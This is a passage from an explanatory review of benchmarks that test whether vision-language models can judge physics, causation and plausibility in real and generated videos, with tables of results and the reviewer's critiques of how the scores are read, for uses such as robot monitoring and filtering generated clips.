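To test VLMs, Thozhiyoor and colleagues needed videos in which such a relation fails. They couldn't film these, and generated videos often contain other visual faults that might reveal the answer, so they used a physics simulator to make "anti-physics" videos without those faults. In one, blocks slide down equal ramps at different rates because their masses differ, and in another, a longer pendulum swings faster than a shorter one.

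Each VLM received a whole video and a short prompt. For the ramps, the prompt began "Check sliding physics of the two blocks" and added that both were made of the same material. The VLM had to answer PASS or FAIL with a brief reason. The prompt did not include the rule, so the VLM had to supply it and judge whether the video followed it. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Correct relation | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 4B | Qwen 32B |
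|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs: the heavier block stretches its spring further | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Friction: blocks of different mass arrive together | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Projectiles: the ball launched from higher up lands further away | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gravity: the times of two falls fit their heights | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Pendulums: the longer one swings more slowly | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
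| Bounces: two identical balls rebound to the same fraction of their drop heights | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Momentum: the ball released from higher up pushes its block further | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Rotational inertia: a solid cylinder rolls down faster than a hollow one | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Thozhiyoor and colleagues give the best result as 67% in their abstract, but the average in their results table is 0.661.

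Springs were easy for the two Gemini models, perhaps because a single frame can show which block hangs lower. On rotational inertia, all four models scored near, at or below chance. The physics is less obvious there, because a hollow cylinder is harder to set spinning only because its mass is further from the centre. Even a cylinder with a very thin wall takes only about 15% longer than a solid one. If the solid cylinder takes one second, the hollow one arrives less than four frames later at 24 frames per second. Gemini samples one frame per second by default, so it might miss both arrivals.

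Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen 32B did worse than Qwen 4B. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that the limitation lies in the models' architecture rather than their size, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for that. The scores don't show whether a model was guessing or had a strong response bias. Both Gemini models are a generation older than Gemini 4 Argon, and newer models may do better.

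### Measuring the video or recalling typical values

A VLM can also answer a question about motion correctly without measuring anything, if it has learned how such objects usually move. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 3,355 questions about 569 videos. Each question gives one quantity, such as the width of a billiard ball (57.4 millimetres), and asks for another, such as the ball's speed. If the ball is 40 pixels wide in the video and moves 200 pixels per second, it travels five times its width, or 28.7 centimetres, each second.

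Answers that are nearly right get partial credit. The score is the share of ten error limits, from 90% down to 5%, that an answer falls within. An answer that is 15% off scores 0.8, and one that is 55% off still scores 0.4. The project's web page lists stricter limits, which start at 50%. People averaged 55.6%, GPT-5.1 scored 53.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.6%.

Li and colleagues then removed the video from a subset of 161 questions and kept the text. GPT-5.1 fell from 56.1 to 39.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 60.9 to 46.1, and Grok 4.1 only from 47.5 to 44.3. GPT-5 rose from 34.2 to 50.8. The researchers describe the differences as modest for most models and conclude that VLMs rely more on prior knowledge than on the video. That seems too strong for GPT-5.1, which lost 30% of its score without the video and so evidently did use it. Still, under lenient scoring, educated guesses can earn many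 points.

In another test, the researchers kept the video the same but multiplied the known quantity by a factor between 0.001 and 700. A model that measured the video and used the number it was given would multiply its answer by the same factor. GPT-5.1's score dropped to 15.4. This test is harder to interpret, because a model could reasonably reject an implausible number, such as a car length of 5,670 metres. In the worked example with that car, though, GPT-5.1 often used that length in its calculations.

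Falling objects are a more worrying case for a judge of generated video. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often gave an acceleration close to the textbook 9.8 m/s², even when the video implied a different value. That answer is right for most real footage, but on a generated clip with half the normal gravity, the model would miss the error it should report.

Asking for the calculation step by step gave worse results for 18 of the 21 models, apparently because they made mistakes in the early steps, such as measuring an object in pixels. Speed and acceleration may be easier to get from a video encoder. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that both are available in the earliest layers of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2.

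Newer VLMs still have this problem. In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested 56 VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, on multiple-choice questions about simulated objects in realistic scenes. The models were fairly good at naming a material but poor at estimating density or mass. A few did better when the researchers covered the part of the image the question was about.

### How much precision an overseer needs

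People aren't good at this either. They got barely more than half of the seven-block towers right, and the belief that heavier things fall faster goes back at least to Aristotle. Getting wrong whether a solid or a hollow cylinder rolls down a ramp faster would be an odd reason to reject a VLM as a robot monitor. A monitor mostly needs to detect large errors and dangers, such as a cup the arm has left half over the edge of a table.

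Precision matters more if a robot will learn from the video. An object takes 0.32 seconds to fall half a metre on Earth, but 0.45 seconds at half that gravity. A robot that learned to catch from clips with half gravity would close its gripper too late. People might not notice the difference, so a judge's agreement with human ratings would not show that it can filter out these clips.

For this job, measurement may be a better choice than asking a VLM for a verdict. Thozhiyoor and colleagues score generated videos by tracking both objects with software and comparing the two quantities that should match, such as the arrival times t₁ and t₂:

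$$S = 1 - \frac{|t_1 - t_2|}{t_1 + t_2}$$

If the blocks arrive after 0.8 and 1.0 seconds, S is 0.89. Real recordings of the ramps scored 0.96 on average, while no generator averaged more than 0.42 across all the tests. But the method needs two comparable objects that start under matched conditions, and most robot videos don't contain them.

*SceneRuler* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines a VLM with measurement, an approach that works for single objects. The VLM describes the scene's structure, such as which object rests on which and when something is in free flight. A separate program then finds the sizes and speeds that best fit the video. On a validation set from QuantiPhy, the method scored 70.9, compared with 62.4 for the strongest alternative. The program also reports when the video doesn't determine the answer, which was the case for 111 of 158 questions.

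SceneRuler can use gravity to work out the scale of a scene, which makes sense for real footage. Using that scale to check gravity in a generated clip would be circular. If the program assumes that a falling cup accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, it will estimate a larger cup when the fall is slow, rather than weaker gravity. To detect wrong gravity, it would have to get the scale from something else, such as the known width of the robot's gripper.

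## Cause, prediction and counterfactuals

When a cup slides across a table near a moving robot arm, a judge may have to work out what made the cup move, what it will do next, and what it would have done if the arm had stayed still. CLEVRER, a 2019 test with simulated videos of colliding objects, calls these explanatory, predictive and counterfactual questions. A judge of generated video mainly needs the explanation, because a cup that moves without a cause violates physics. A monitor of a real robot needs the prediction early enough to stop the arm. The counterfactual matters for choosing between actions or deciding whether the robot was to blame for an accident.

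Counterfactuals also supply a common definition of cause, under which the arm made the cup move if the cup would otherwise have stayed where it was. This definition fits most robot videos, but philosophers have long known of exceptions. If one ball knocks the cup over just before a second ball would have done so, the first ball caused the fall even though the cup would have fallen anyway. So a judge also has to follow the contacts that took place.

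### Michotte's launching displays

People often seem to see a cause without having to work it out. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte studied this in *The Perception of Causality* (1946). In his basic display, a square moves towards a second square and stops on reaching it, and the second immediately moves off in the same direction. Observers report that the first square launched the second, although they know they are watching flat shapes.

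Michotte then changed one detail at a time. With a delay of about 150 milliseconds or more before the second square moved, most observers saw two separate movements. A gap between the squares also weakened the impression of a collision, and a large enough gap removed it.

A judgment about whether one event caused another can depend on a few frames and a few pixels. At 24 frames per second, a 150-millisecond delay lasts less than four frames, so a model that samples one frame per second could easily miss it.

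Delay and distance are only clues to causation. No object in Michotte's displays actually pushed another, and real causes can act late or without visible contact, as when a nudged bottle wobbles before it falls or a magnet pulls a screw. A judge that flagged every delay or gap would wrongly flag real footage.

### Answering without watching

Most tests of causal understanding use multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer without seeing the video. GPT-4o did so about half the time in Motamed and colleagues' test.

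Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, measured how common this is in 115 video benchmarks. They gave models only part of each test and compared their scores with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which received 32 frames per video. On 17 benchmarks, models that saw only the answer options came within five percentage points of Gemini's score. Models came that close on 13 more when they also saw the question, and on another five when they could learn from other items in the benchmark. The problem was more common in benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 (34%) than in older ones (19%). Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now help to write many questions, leave clues in the wording.

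They also shuffled the frames, and models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy across 51 benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can tell whether the gripper or the cup moved first. Order may still have mattered, because a model can sometimes infer it from the shuffled frames, for example when a glass is whole in one and broken in another.

In *ChronoPhyBench*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary multiple-choice questions about real videos of physical events. GPT-5.4 got 98.2% right with the video and 95.0% without it. When the questions contained a false statement about the video, such as the wrong direction for a moving train, GPT-5.4 still scored 93.7%, while Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 93.6% to 48.6%. GPT-5.4 could apparently use the video when it had to, and the ordinary questions rarely required it. The researchers' conclusion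 that leading models often bypass visual reasoning therefore goes too far for GPT-5.4.

Zhu and colleagues therefore added two tasks whose answers are images. In one, the model watches the start of an event and picks the frame that comes next. In the other, it puts later frames in order.

| | Guessing | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the next frame from three | 33.3 | 52.5 | 72.5 |
| Pick the next frame from six | 16.7 | 37.5 | 70.5 |
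| Put three frames in order | 16.7 | 32.5 | 72.0 |
| Put four frames in order | 4.2 | 16.0 | 40.5 |

A typical mistake was to choose a frame from too late in the event. In one video, a hairdryer blows at a piece of paper. The right answer shows the paper starting to flutter, but a model chose a frame in which the paper was already far away. A model can answer many written questions by knowing how an event usually ends, but to judge whether contact in a video obeys physics, it has to check the steps in between.

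Another safeguard is the minimal pair, two videos with a small difference that changes the right answer. For example, an arm might push a cup to the left in one video and to the right in the other. Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025) built a test of about 55,000 items this way in *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*. The videos include robot recordings. Both videos in a pair come with the same question, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right, and a model that ignores the video and always gives the same answer gets none.

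People got both videos right in 92.9% of pairs, and the best open model of the time did so in 40.2%. If that model had got one video right in each of the other pairs, its accuracy on single videos would have been about 70%. Scoring each video separately can therefore make the same performance look much better.

### The gap between people and models in 2025

In *CausalVQA*, Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to first-person videos of activities such as basketball, climbing and cooking. They wrote a second version of each draft question, rewording the wrong answers and reordering all five options. They then removed about 39% of the questions because a language model could answer both versions without the video. In the final test, a model had to get both versions right to get credit for a question.

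The table compares people with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the study. It also gives Gemini's score when each version counts separately.

| Question type | What it asks | People | Gemini, both versions right | Gemini, each version separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What happened | 90.6 | 76.0 | 84.2 |
| Planning | Which steps would reach a goal, or why someone did something | 84.0 | 68.8 | 75.9 |
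| Anticipation | What will happen next | 83.5 | 45.2 | 57.2 |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened if something had been different | 76.6 | 49.5 | 61.8 |
| Hypothetical | What else could happen in this situation | 75.9 | 52.2 | 66.4 |
| All | | 84.8 | 61.7 | 71.6 |

Foss and colleagues report a gap of about 23 points between people and Gemini. That comparison is unfair to Gemini, because no person answered both versions of a question. When each version counts separately, the gap is about 13 points overall and 26 on anticipation. The researchers also dropped questions on which most people disagreed with the official answer, which raises the human score.

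The filtering didn't remove every shortcut. Without seeing the video, a different language model still got both versions right for 25% of the questions, compared with 4% expected from guessing. People who saw only the last frame scored 71.8%. Many of the questions therefore required an image but not a sequence of events.

Gemini's weakness on anticipation is the most relevant result for robot monitoring, but it is now mostly out of date. Gemini was tested on only ten frames per video with its reasoning mode turned off, and far stronger models have come out since. Even a model from the same generation can do better on a different test. In *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.6% on predicting the future, compared with 80% for people and 25% for guessing.

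### PhysVista and the current models

For newer models, the best evidence comes from PhysVista, published in October 2026. Peng and colleagues divide physical understanding into seeing, reasoning and assessment, and use both real and generated videos. The reasoning part has 920 questions in six tasks. Some wrong options describe a different event, while others describe the right event but get an amount wrong, such as by saying that an object stops just before a line instead of on it. The researchers removed questions that could be answered without the video.

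Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 is at least half a year older.

| Task | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put shuffled frames in order | 150 | 52.0 | 90.7 | 82.7 |
| Critique a violation and choose a correction | 100 | 82.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| Name the physical mechanism | 192 | 68.8 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| Predict the outcome | 135 | 48.1 | 58.5 | 46.7 |
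| Say what would happen under a changed condition | 119 | 37.0 | 49.6 | 44.5 |
| List the violated principles (F1) | 224 | 41.5 | 51.6 | 44.5 |

Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 4.6 on every task. The largest gain was in ordering frames, though two older models from other companies, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro and Kimi K2.5, had already scored 90% or more on that task. The gains of 10 to 13 points on prediction and counterfactuals look more like an advance over older models, since none in the study scored above 48.1% on prediction or 42.0% on counterfactuals. But there were so few questions that part of each gain could be luck. Not every newer model improved, either, as GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse on prediction than its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

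The low scores on prediction and counterfactuals may be partly due to the questions. In the prediction task, the right answer describes what happened in the rest of the video. If a generator made that video, the rest may break physics, and a model that predicts lawful motion could be marked wrong. This could also help explain the large drop that Peng and colleagues found on generated videos in this task, which they attribute to shallow physical reasoning.

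PhysVista's counterfactual questions change something in a filmed scene, such as replacing an icy surface with a cobbled road. The changed scene was never filmed, so the correct answer is the option ranked best in the researchers' writing and checking process. PhysVista also has no human accuracy score, so it's unclear how far a score of 50% is below human performance.

### Explaining a violation and finding one

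The gap between 87% on critique and 52% on listing violated principles looks like the most important result for oversight. In the critique task, every clip contains exactly one violation and one of the options describes how to correct it, so the model can assume something is wrong and only has to pick the best account of it. To list the violated principles, it has to decide separately for each option whether the video breaks that rule.

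The two numbers are on different scales, however. The list task uses F1, which combines the correct choices (true positives, TP), the wrong ones (false positives, FP) and the omissions (false negatives, FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

If a clip violates gravity and solidity, and the model picks gravity and continuity, one of its two picks is correct and it has found one of the two violations, so its F1 is 0.5. F1 has no fixed chance level. If a third of all the options were correct, a model that always picked every option would also score 0.5. On a stricter measure, Opus 5.5 got the whole list right for only 15.6% of the clips and GPT-6 Sol for 20.5%. These scores are also hard to interpret, because the highest, 21.0%, came from Qwen3-VL 8B, one of the weakest models on the other tasks.

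Other PhysVista results support the same conclusion. When asked to mark when a violation occurred, Opus 5.5 gave intervals that had an average overlap of 0.55 with the human ones. Overlap here is the time two intervals share divided by the total time they cover. If the violation lasts from second two to second four and the model answers three to five, the overlap is 0.33. Opus 5.5's plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.59 with the reference scores, which makes them useful but far from reliable.

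A model therefore seems better at explaining a violation it has been told about than at finding one. Someone who tests a judge by asking "What is physically wrong with this clip?" may get a convincing answer and overestimate how often the judge would flag such clips unprompted. The critique task also contains no clips without violations, so a score of 87% does not measure false alarms. A model that explains real violations well might also invent an equally fluent explanation for a video with no errors. It is safer to have a person or a tracking program flag the clip first, and then have the VLM explain the problem.

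### Rebuilding the scene and running it

A simulator can answer counterfactual questions directly, for example by removing an object and running the scene again. In *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a VLM directs specialised programs that rebuild a video as a simulated scene. The programs outline each object, reconstruct its 3D shape, and track its position and orientation. PhysMind then looks for the starting speeds, friction, bounciness and relative masses that best reproduce the tracked motion.

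It computes this motion with formulas instead of advancing the scene in small time steps. For example, when an object of mass m₁ and speed v hits a stationary object of mass m₂ head-on, it transfers the momentum

$$J = \frac{(1+e)\,v}{1/m_1 + 1/m_2}$$

where e is the bounciness, from 0 to 1. The struck object leaves with speed J/m₂. Suppose a one-kilogram block moving at 2 metres per second hits another one-kilogram block, and e is 0.5. The second block leaves at 1.5 metres per second and, if its friction coefficient is 0.2, slides 57 centimetres. If it weighs three kilograms instead, it leaves at 0.75 metres per second and slides only 14 centimetres. Two videos can therefore start with the same picture and end differently because of a mass that nobody can see.

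Once the scene exists, the VLM can inspect it, let it continue past the end of the video, or remove an object and run it again. On CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, PhysMind got 70.6% right, compared with 51.3% for GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, the VLM that PhysMind uses. In a smaller experiment, Yang, Zeng and colleagues let the VLM see the tracked paths but not run the scene. Its counterfactual score fell from 71.9% to 16.2%, so running the changed scene accounts for most of the benefit. On prediction questions, where a model can often extend the visible motion, GPT-5.5 got 85.7% right and PhysMind 67.0%.

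CLEVRER's simple objects on a flat table suit PhysMind's formulas. Physion++, which also uses simulated videos, is harder. Each scene reveals something about an object's mass, friction or bounciness, and the model must then predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one. In three of the five types of scene, a curtain hides the objects while they change places, so the model must apply what it learned to a new arrangement.

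PhysMind got 59.6% of single scenes right, only six scenes more than GPT-5.5. Physion++ also groups its scenes into matched pairs, which start the prediction phase with the same arrangement but differ in the hidden property and the outcome. PhysMind got both scenes right in 27.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. The percentages imply these counts:

| | Single scenes right (of 384) | Pairs with both right (of 192) | Pairs with one right | Pairs with neither right |
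|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysMind | 229 | 52 | 125 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 223 | 43 | 137 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 198 | 28 | 142 | 22 |

The two scenes in a pair have opposite outcomes, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer to both. PhysMind did this in 65% of pairs, which is why its pair score is so much lower than its single-scene score. When it gave different answers, both were correct in 52 of 67 pairs, so its estimates of the hidden properties contain information but are often too imprecise to change the prediction. When objects have not yet collided, PhysMind also has to guess their relative masses partly from appearance. A robot monitor would have the same trouble distinguishing a full mug from an empty one that looks the same from outside.

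PhysMind's reconstruction might also help detect physics violations in generated video. PhysMind fits motion that obeys physics to whatever it tracks, so a cup that starts sliding before the gripper arrives should fit badly, and the size of the mismatch could serve as a violation score. But PhysMind's published tests use only videos from physics simulators. They don't show whether the mismatch from a real violation would be distinguishable from ordinary tracking errors, which were already a leading cause of its wrong answers on CLEVRER.

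## Telling possible from impossible in generated video

In a simulator, researchers know which events are impossible because they set them up. Errors in ordinary generated videos are unplanned, so researchers usually compare a vision-language model's verdict with a person's. Agreement then depends partly on how well the model detects violations and partly on how readily it flags videos in general.

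### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose one judge flags 80% of the clips with violations and 40% of the sound ones, while another flags 60% and 20%. The first catches more violations but also raises twice as many false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, gives a way to compare them. It assumes that a judge gives each clip an internal violation score and flags every clip above some threshold. The scores of sound clips follow a bell curve, and the scores of violating clips follow the same curve, shifted upwards. Sensitivity is the size of that shift in standard deviations:

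$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the hit rate (the share of violating clips that the judge flags), F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.6) is 0.25, z(0.4) is -0.25, and z(0.2) is -0.84. The first judge therefore has a d' of 0.84 + 0.25, and the second has a d' of 0.25 + 0.84. Both are about 1.1, so the judges are equally good at telling the two kinds of clip apart.

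They differ in response bias, which depends on where the threshold lies:

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The first judge has a c of -0.3 and the second has a c of 0.3. A positive c means the judge is biased against flagging.

If the bell-curve assumption holds, both judges have an AUROC of 0.78, but they make different errors. In a batch of 1,000 clips with 40 violations, the first judge misses 8 violations and wrongly flags 384 valid clips, while the second misses 16 and wrongly flags 192. Someone who can easily generate more clips might prefer the first. A few words in the prompt may be enough to change a judge's threshold, but raising its sensitivity is harder because the judge has to get more information out of the video.

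### Telling a VLM that the video is generated

In *PhyDetEx*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested how such words affect VLMs. They used 535 generated videos with violations and 650 real videos from an older test, Impossible Videos. In one prompt they asked whether the motion "adheres to the real world", and in another they added that AI had generated the video. The hit rates and false-alarm rates below come from their results, and the d' values come from the formula above.

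| Model | Hits (%), not told → told | False alarms (%), not told → told | d', not told → told |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 52.3 → 87.3 | 23.1 → 51.7 | 0.79 → 1.10 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 65.2 → 90.5 | 22.0 → 48.5 | 1.16 → 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53.1 → 64.9 | 26.2 → 30.2 | 0.72 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 46.0 → 60.8 | 5.4 → 17.5 | 1.51 → 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 51.2 → 56.1 | 11.5 → 12.9 | 1.23 → 1.28 |
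| Average | 53.6 → 71.9 | 17.6 → 32.2 | 1.08 → 1.17 |

The extra sentence mostly made the models flag more clips, both possible and impossible. On average, c fell by about 0.5, from 0.45 to -0.07, while sensitivity rose by only 0.09. Sensitivity changed by about 0.3 in two of the models, which is probably too much to be luck, but it rose in one and fell in the other.

Wang and colleagues conclude that VLMs have a latent understanding of physics but tend to treat videos as real. The results support the claim about this tendency better than the claim about understanding. Sensitivity did not rise clearly, as it should have if the prompt had helped the models use knowledge they already had. Wang and colleagues also point out that the models' explanations improved. But a model that labels a violating clip plausible can hardly earn a good mark for explaining the violation, so the marks would tend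 to rise with the hit rate even without better understanding.

They recommend the F1 score as a guard against response bias, but their F1 treats "plausible" as the positive class, so it rewards a judge that calls every clip plausible. On their own balanced test of 500 clips, such a judge would score 66.7, compared with 50 for random guessing. MiniCPM-V 4.5 caught only 10.4% of the violations in that test and still got an F1 of 68.0. Its bias toward "plausible" is much easier to see from its d' (sensitivity) of 0.7 and its c (response bias) of 1.6.

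### What fine-tuning improves

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the bias through training. They took real videos with captions, had a language model rewrite each caption to include an impossible event, and gave the new caption to a video generator. After filtering, they had 2,588 pairs, each a real video and a generated one of a similar scene. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B to answer yes or no and explain why.

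Results depended heavily on the balance of the training data. A version trained only on violating clips flagged every video, including all 650 real ones in Impossible Videos. A version trained on clips that did not all come in pairs caught 2.4% of the violations there.

A model trained on pairs of real and generated videos can learn to flag whatever looks generated. To check for this, the researchers included 102 generated clips among the 250 physically sound clips in their own test. The fine-tuned model passed 223 of the 250, and 148 were real, so it must have passed at least 75 generated ones. It had evidently learned more than the difference between real and generated footage. It may still have used visual quality as a clue, since the clips that violated physics came from three small open generators, while the researchers describe the physically sound generated clips as high-quality.

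Motamed and colleagues changed the model's design as well as its training. Their method, TRAVL, adds two steps between the vision encoder and the language model. In the first, patches within a frame exchange information, which should help with errors such as a cup that changes shape. In the second, a tracking program follows the centre of each patch through the video, and patches exchange information across frames only if they lie on the same track:

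$$y_i = \sum_{j:\,M_{ij}=1} w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here M is 1 if patches i and j share a track, v is the information in patch j, and w is a learned weight, with the weights for each patch adding up to 1. This links a patch showing a cup in one frame to the patches that show the same cup later, wherever it has moved. If the cup jumps or vanishes, the link should break or connect patches that don't match. The researchers trained only these steps and the projector, using 3,482 videos.

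For testing, the researchers built ImplausiBench from 150 real videos. They gave the first frame of each to a video generator and retried until the result clearly violated physics. Both videos in a pair start from the same image, so a judge can't tell them apart by the scene alone. The table shows how the fine-tuned models did on yes/no verdicts in the two studies.

| Judge | Test | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | d' |
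|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Wang and colleagues' own test | 57.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| The same, fine-tuned | Wang and colleagues' own test | 75.6 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | ImplausiBench | 10.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| The same, plain fine-tuning | ImplausiBench | 83.3 | 54.7 | 0.8 |
| The same, with TRAVL | ImplausiBench | 84.0 | 42.7 | 1.2 |

Wang and colleagues' model improved in both columns, by more than chance would explain. LLaVA-NeXT's hit rate rose far more, from 10% to 84%, but most of that rise came from a change of threshold. Plain fine-tuning did not raise its sensitivity. TRAVL may have raised it by about 0.3, but with 150 videos of each kind, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

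When Motamed and colleagues had people check the models' explanations, TRAVL correctly judged 52.7% of the violating videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.3%. But Gemini correctly judged every real video, while TRAVL did so for fewer than half. Choosing a judge by its score on violating videos alone would therefore be a mistake for many uses. Every physically plausible video in ImplausiBench is also real, so even the gain in d' could come partly from recognising generated footage rather than physics violations.

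### Scores that collapse

In PhysVista, Peng and colleagues asked models to rate the plausibility of videos from 1 to 5 and to pick the more plausible of two videos. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's ratings and the reference scores, which measures how closely the two agree on the order of the videos, and the percentage of comparisons the model got right.

| Model | Rank correlation | Comparisons right (%) |
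|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.57 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.35 | 59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.02 | 50 |

The two newest models, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, were clearly better at rating than their predecessors. The weakest results are partly due to what Peng and colleagues call score collapse. On the five-point scale, Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 gave most videos the top score, whether real or generated, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 defaulted to the lowest. This response bias does more damage than a badly placed threshold, because no threshold can separate two clips that both scored 5. Where the logits are available, averaging the five scores, weighted by their probabilities, might recover some of the lost differences.

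Even the correlations of about 0.6 may overstate how well the models judge generated video. The reference score for every real video is 5, so a judge can do well by recognising real footage. Suppose a quarter of the videos were real and the rest were spread evenly over the five scores. A judge that gave every real video a 5 and every generated one a 3 would have a rank correlation of 0.62, about the same as GPT-6 Sol's, although it could not tell a good generated clip from a terrible one. PhysVista may contain a different share of real videos, and GPT-6 Sol may well do more than recognise real footage, but the overall correlation can't show whether it does.

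Comparisons avoid the threshold problem, since the judge only has to decide which of two videos is more plausible. Accuracy was highest when one video was real and the other generated, because real footage is easier to recognise, and dropped when both were generated. Most of the generated pairs showed similar content and differed by at most two points in their human ratings. A judge may have to decide, for example, whether a cup that slides too early is worse than a cup that changes shape. People may disagree too, so some of the official answers are probably debatable.

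When both videos in a pair were real, models made a different error. They tended to pick one as more plausible, though the right answer was neither. This lowers the overall percentages and makes them a poor guide to how well a judge would rank a generator's output.

### Recognising the generator instead of the error

Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsLENS*, removed the option of recognising real footage by using only generated clips. They took 80 starting frames from real robot videos and had four generators continue them, which gave 439 clips. A member of the research team rated each clip's physics from 1 to 4. The researchers then tested how well an automatic evaluator could separate the clips that people had rated 3 or 4 from the rest. It combined the answers of ten open VLMs with measurements of motion, such as how many tracked points vanished in the middle of the picture.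 (It can also report when an error happened, but they did not test that.)

The full evaluator reached an AUROC of 0.72 on plausibility. The researchers compared it with a baseline that ignored each clip's content and scored the clip with its generator's average human rating. On the 119 clips whose prompts described a property not visible in the starting frame, such as an object being unusually heavy, this baseline reached 0.72 and the full evaluator 0.71.

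The baseline works because the generators differed so much. On these 119 clips, the average rating was 3.10 for MAGI, 2.24 for HunyuanVideo 1.5, 2.07 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 1.53 for Wan 2.2. A simpler case shows how far this can go. Suppose generators A and B each make 100 clips, of which 80 from A and 20 from B are sound. A judge that recognises the generator gives every clip from B the higher violation score. There are 10,000 ways to pair a violating clip with a sound one:

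| Violating clip from | Sound clip from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 6,400 | Right |
| A | A | 1,600 | Tie |
| B | B | 1,600 | Tie |
| A | B | 400 | Wrong |

With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.80, but the judge's scores don't indicate which of A's clips contain violations, or which of B's.

A high agreement figure from a benchmark that mixes generators may not show that a VLM can judge physics. The VLM could be responding to something else that differs between generators, such as sharpness, texture or the amount of movement, even if it can't identify the generator. PhysVista takes its generated clips from VideoPhy-2, a dataset that covers several generators, so its correlations may have the same weakness. Clues like sharpness don't help someone filter the output of one generator, because all the clips share them. They could also badly mislead someone ranking new generators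 if one of them makes sharp videos with poor physics.

Calculating AUROC separately for each generator fixes this problem. The baseline then scores exactly 0.5, while the full evaluator still scores 0.67 on the same 119 clips. The evaluator therefore did detect something about individual clips, but 0.67 is too low to rely on for filtering. If a benchmark reports only the overall AUROC, readers can't tell what the per-generator AUROC would be.

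Milkey and colleagues also found that a video can have plausible physics without being useful. MAGI got the highest ratings partly because its robots often barely moved. Only two of its 30 clips, out of 119 in total, showed the task being completed, so a filter that kept the most plausible clips would keep many in which the robot barely moves. Other clips looked right but didn't match the prompt. When the prompt described tea as thick as molasses, all four generators showed it pouring like ordinary tea. Of the 47 clips that people rated as plausible, 34 did not show the property stated in the prompt.

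### Asking about particular errors

The wording of the question made a large difference in PhysicsLENS. When Milkey and colleagues asked directly how physically plausible a video was, the ten VLMs had an average AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing. They then asked about particular errors, such as objects that pass through each other, vanish, float, or move with nothing touching them. They also told the models to ignore whether the task succeeded and how much motion there was.

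| | Direct question | Question about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.61 | 0.59 |

These AUROCs cover the 320 clips whose prompts matched the starting frame. Eight of the ten models improved overall. Part of the gain may come from MAGI's motionless robots. A model asked about plausibility might mark down a robot that fails to do its task, while the human raters gave such clips high marks for physics. Telling the model to ignore success and motion would correct that without making it any better at finding violations. But the new question also helped on ordinary generated videos from VideoPhy-2, where Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 0.645 to 0.720, so motionless robots probably don't explain the whole gain.

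Models were worse at identifying the type of error than at detecting one. When all the clips contained violations and a model had to separate one type from the others, the average AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.58 for most types, though it reached 0.82 for fluids. This task is ambiguous because two-thirds of the violating clips contained more than one type. Models were also poor at judging whether a clip showed the property in its prompt, averaging 0.57 even though the question described the outcome to look for.

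If the list of errors matters, different models may need different lists. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, developed a method called JudgeFit to find one for each judge. It works in steps:

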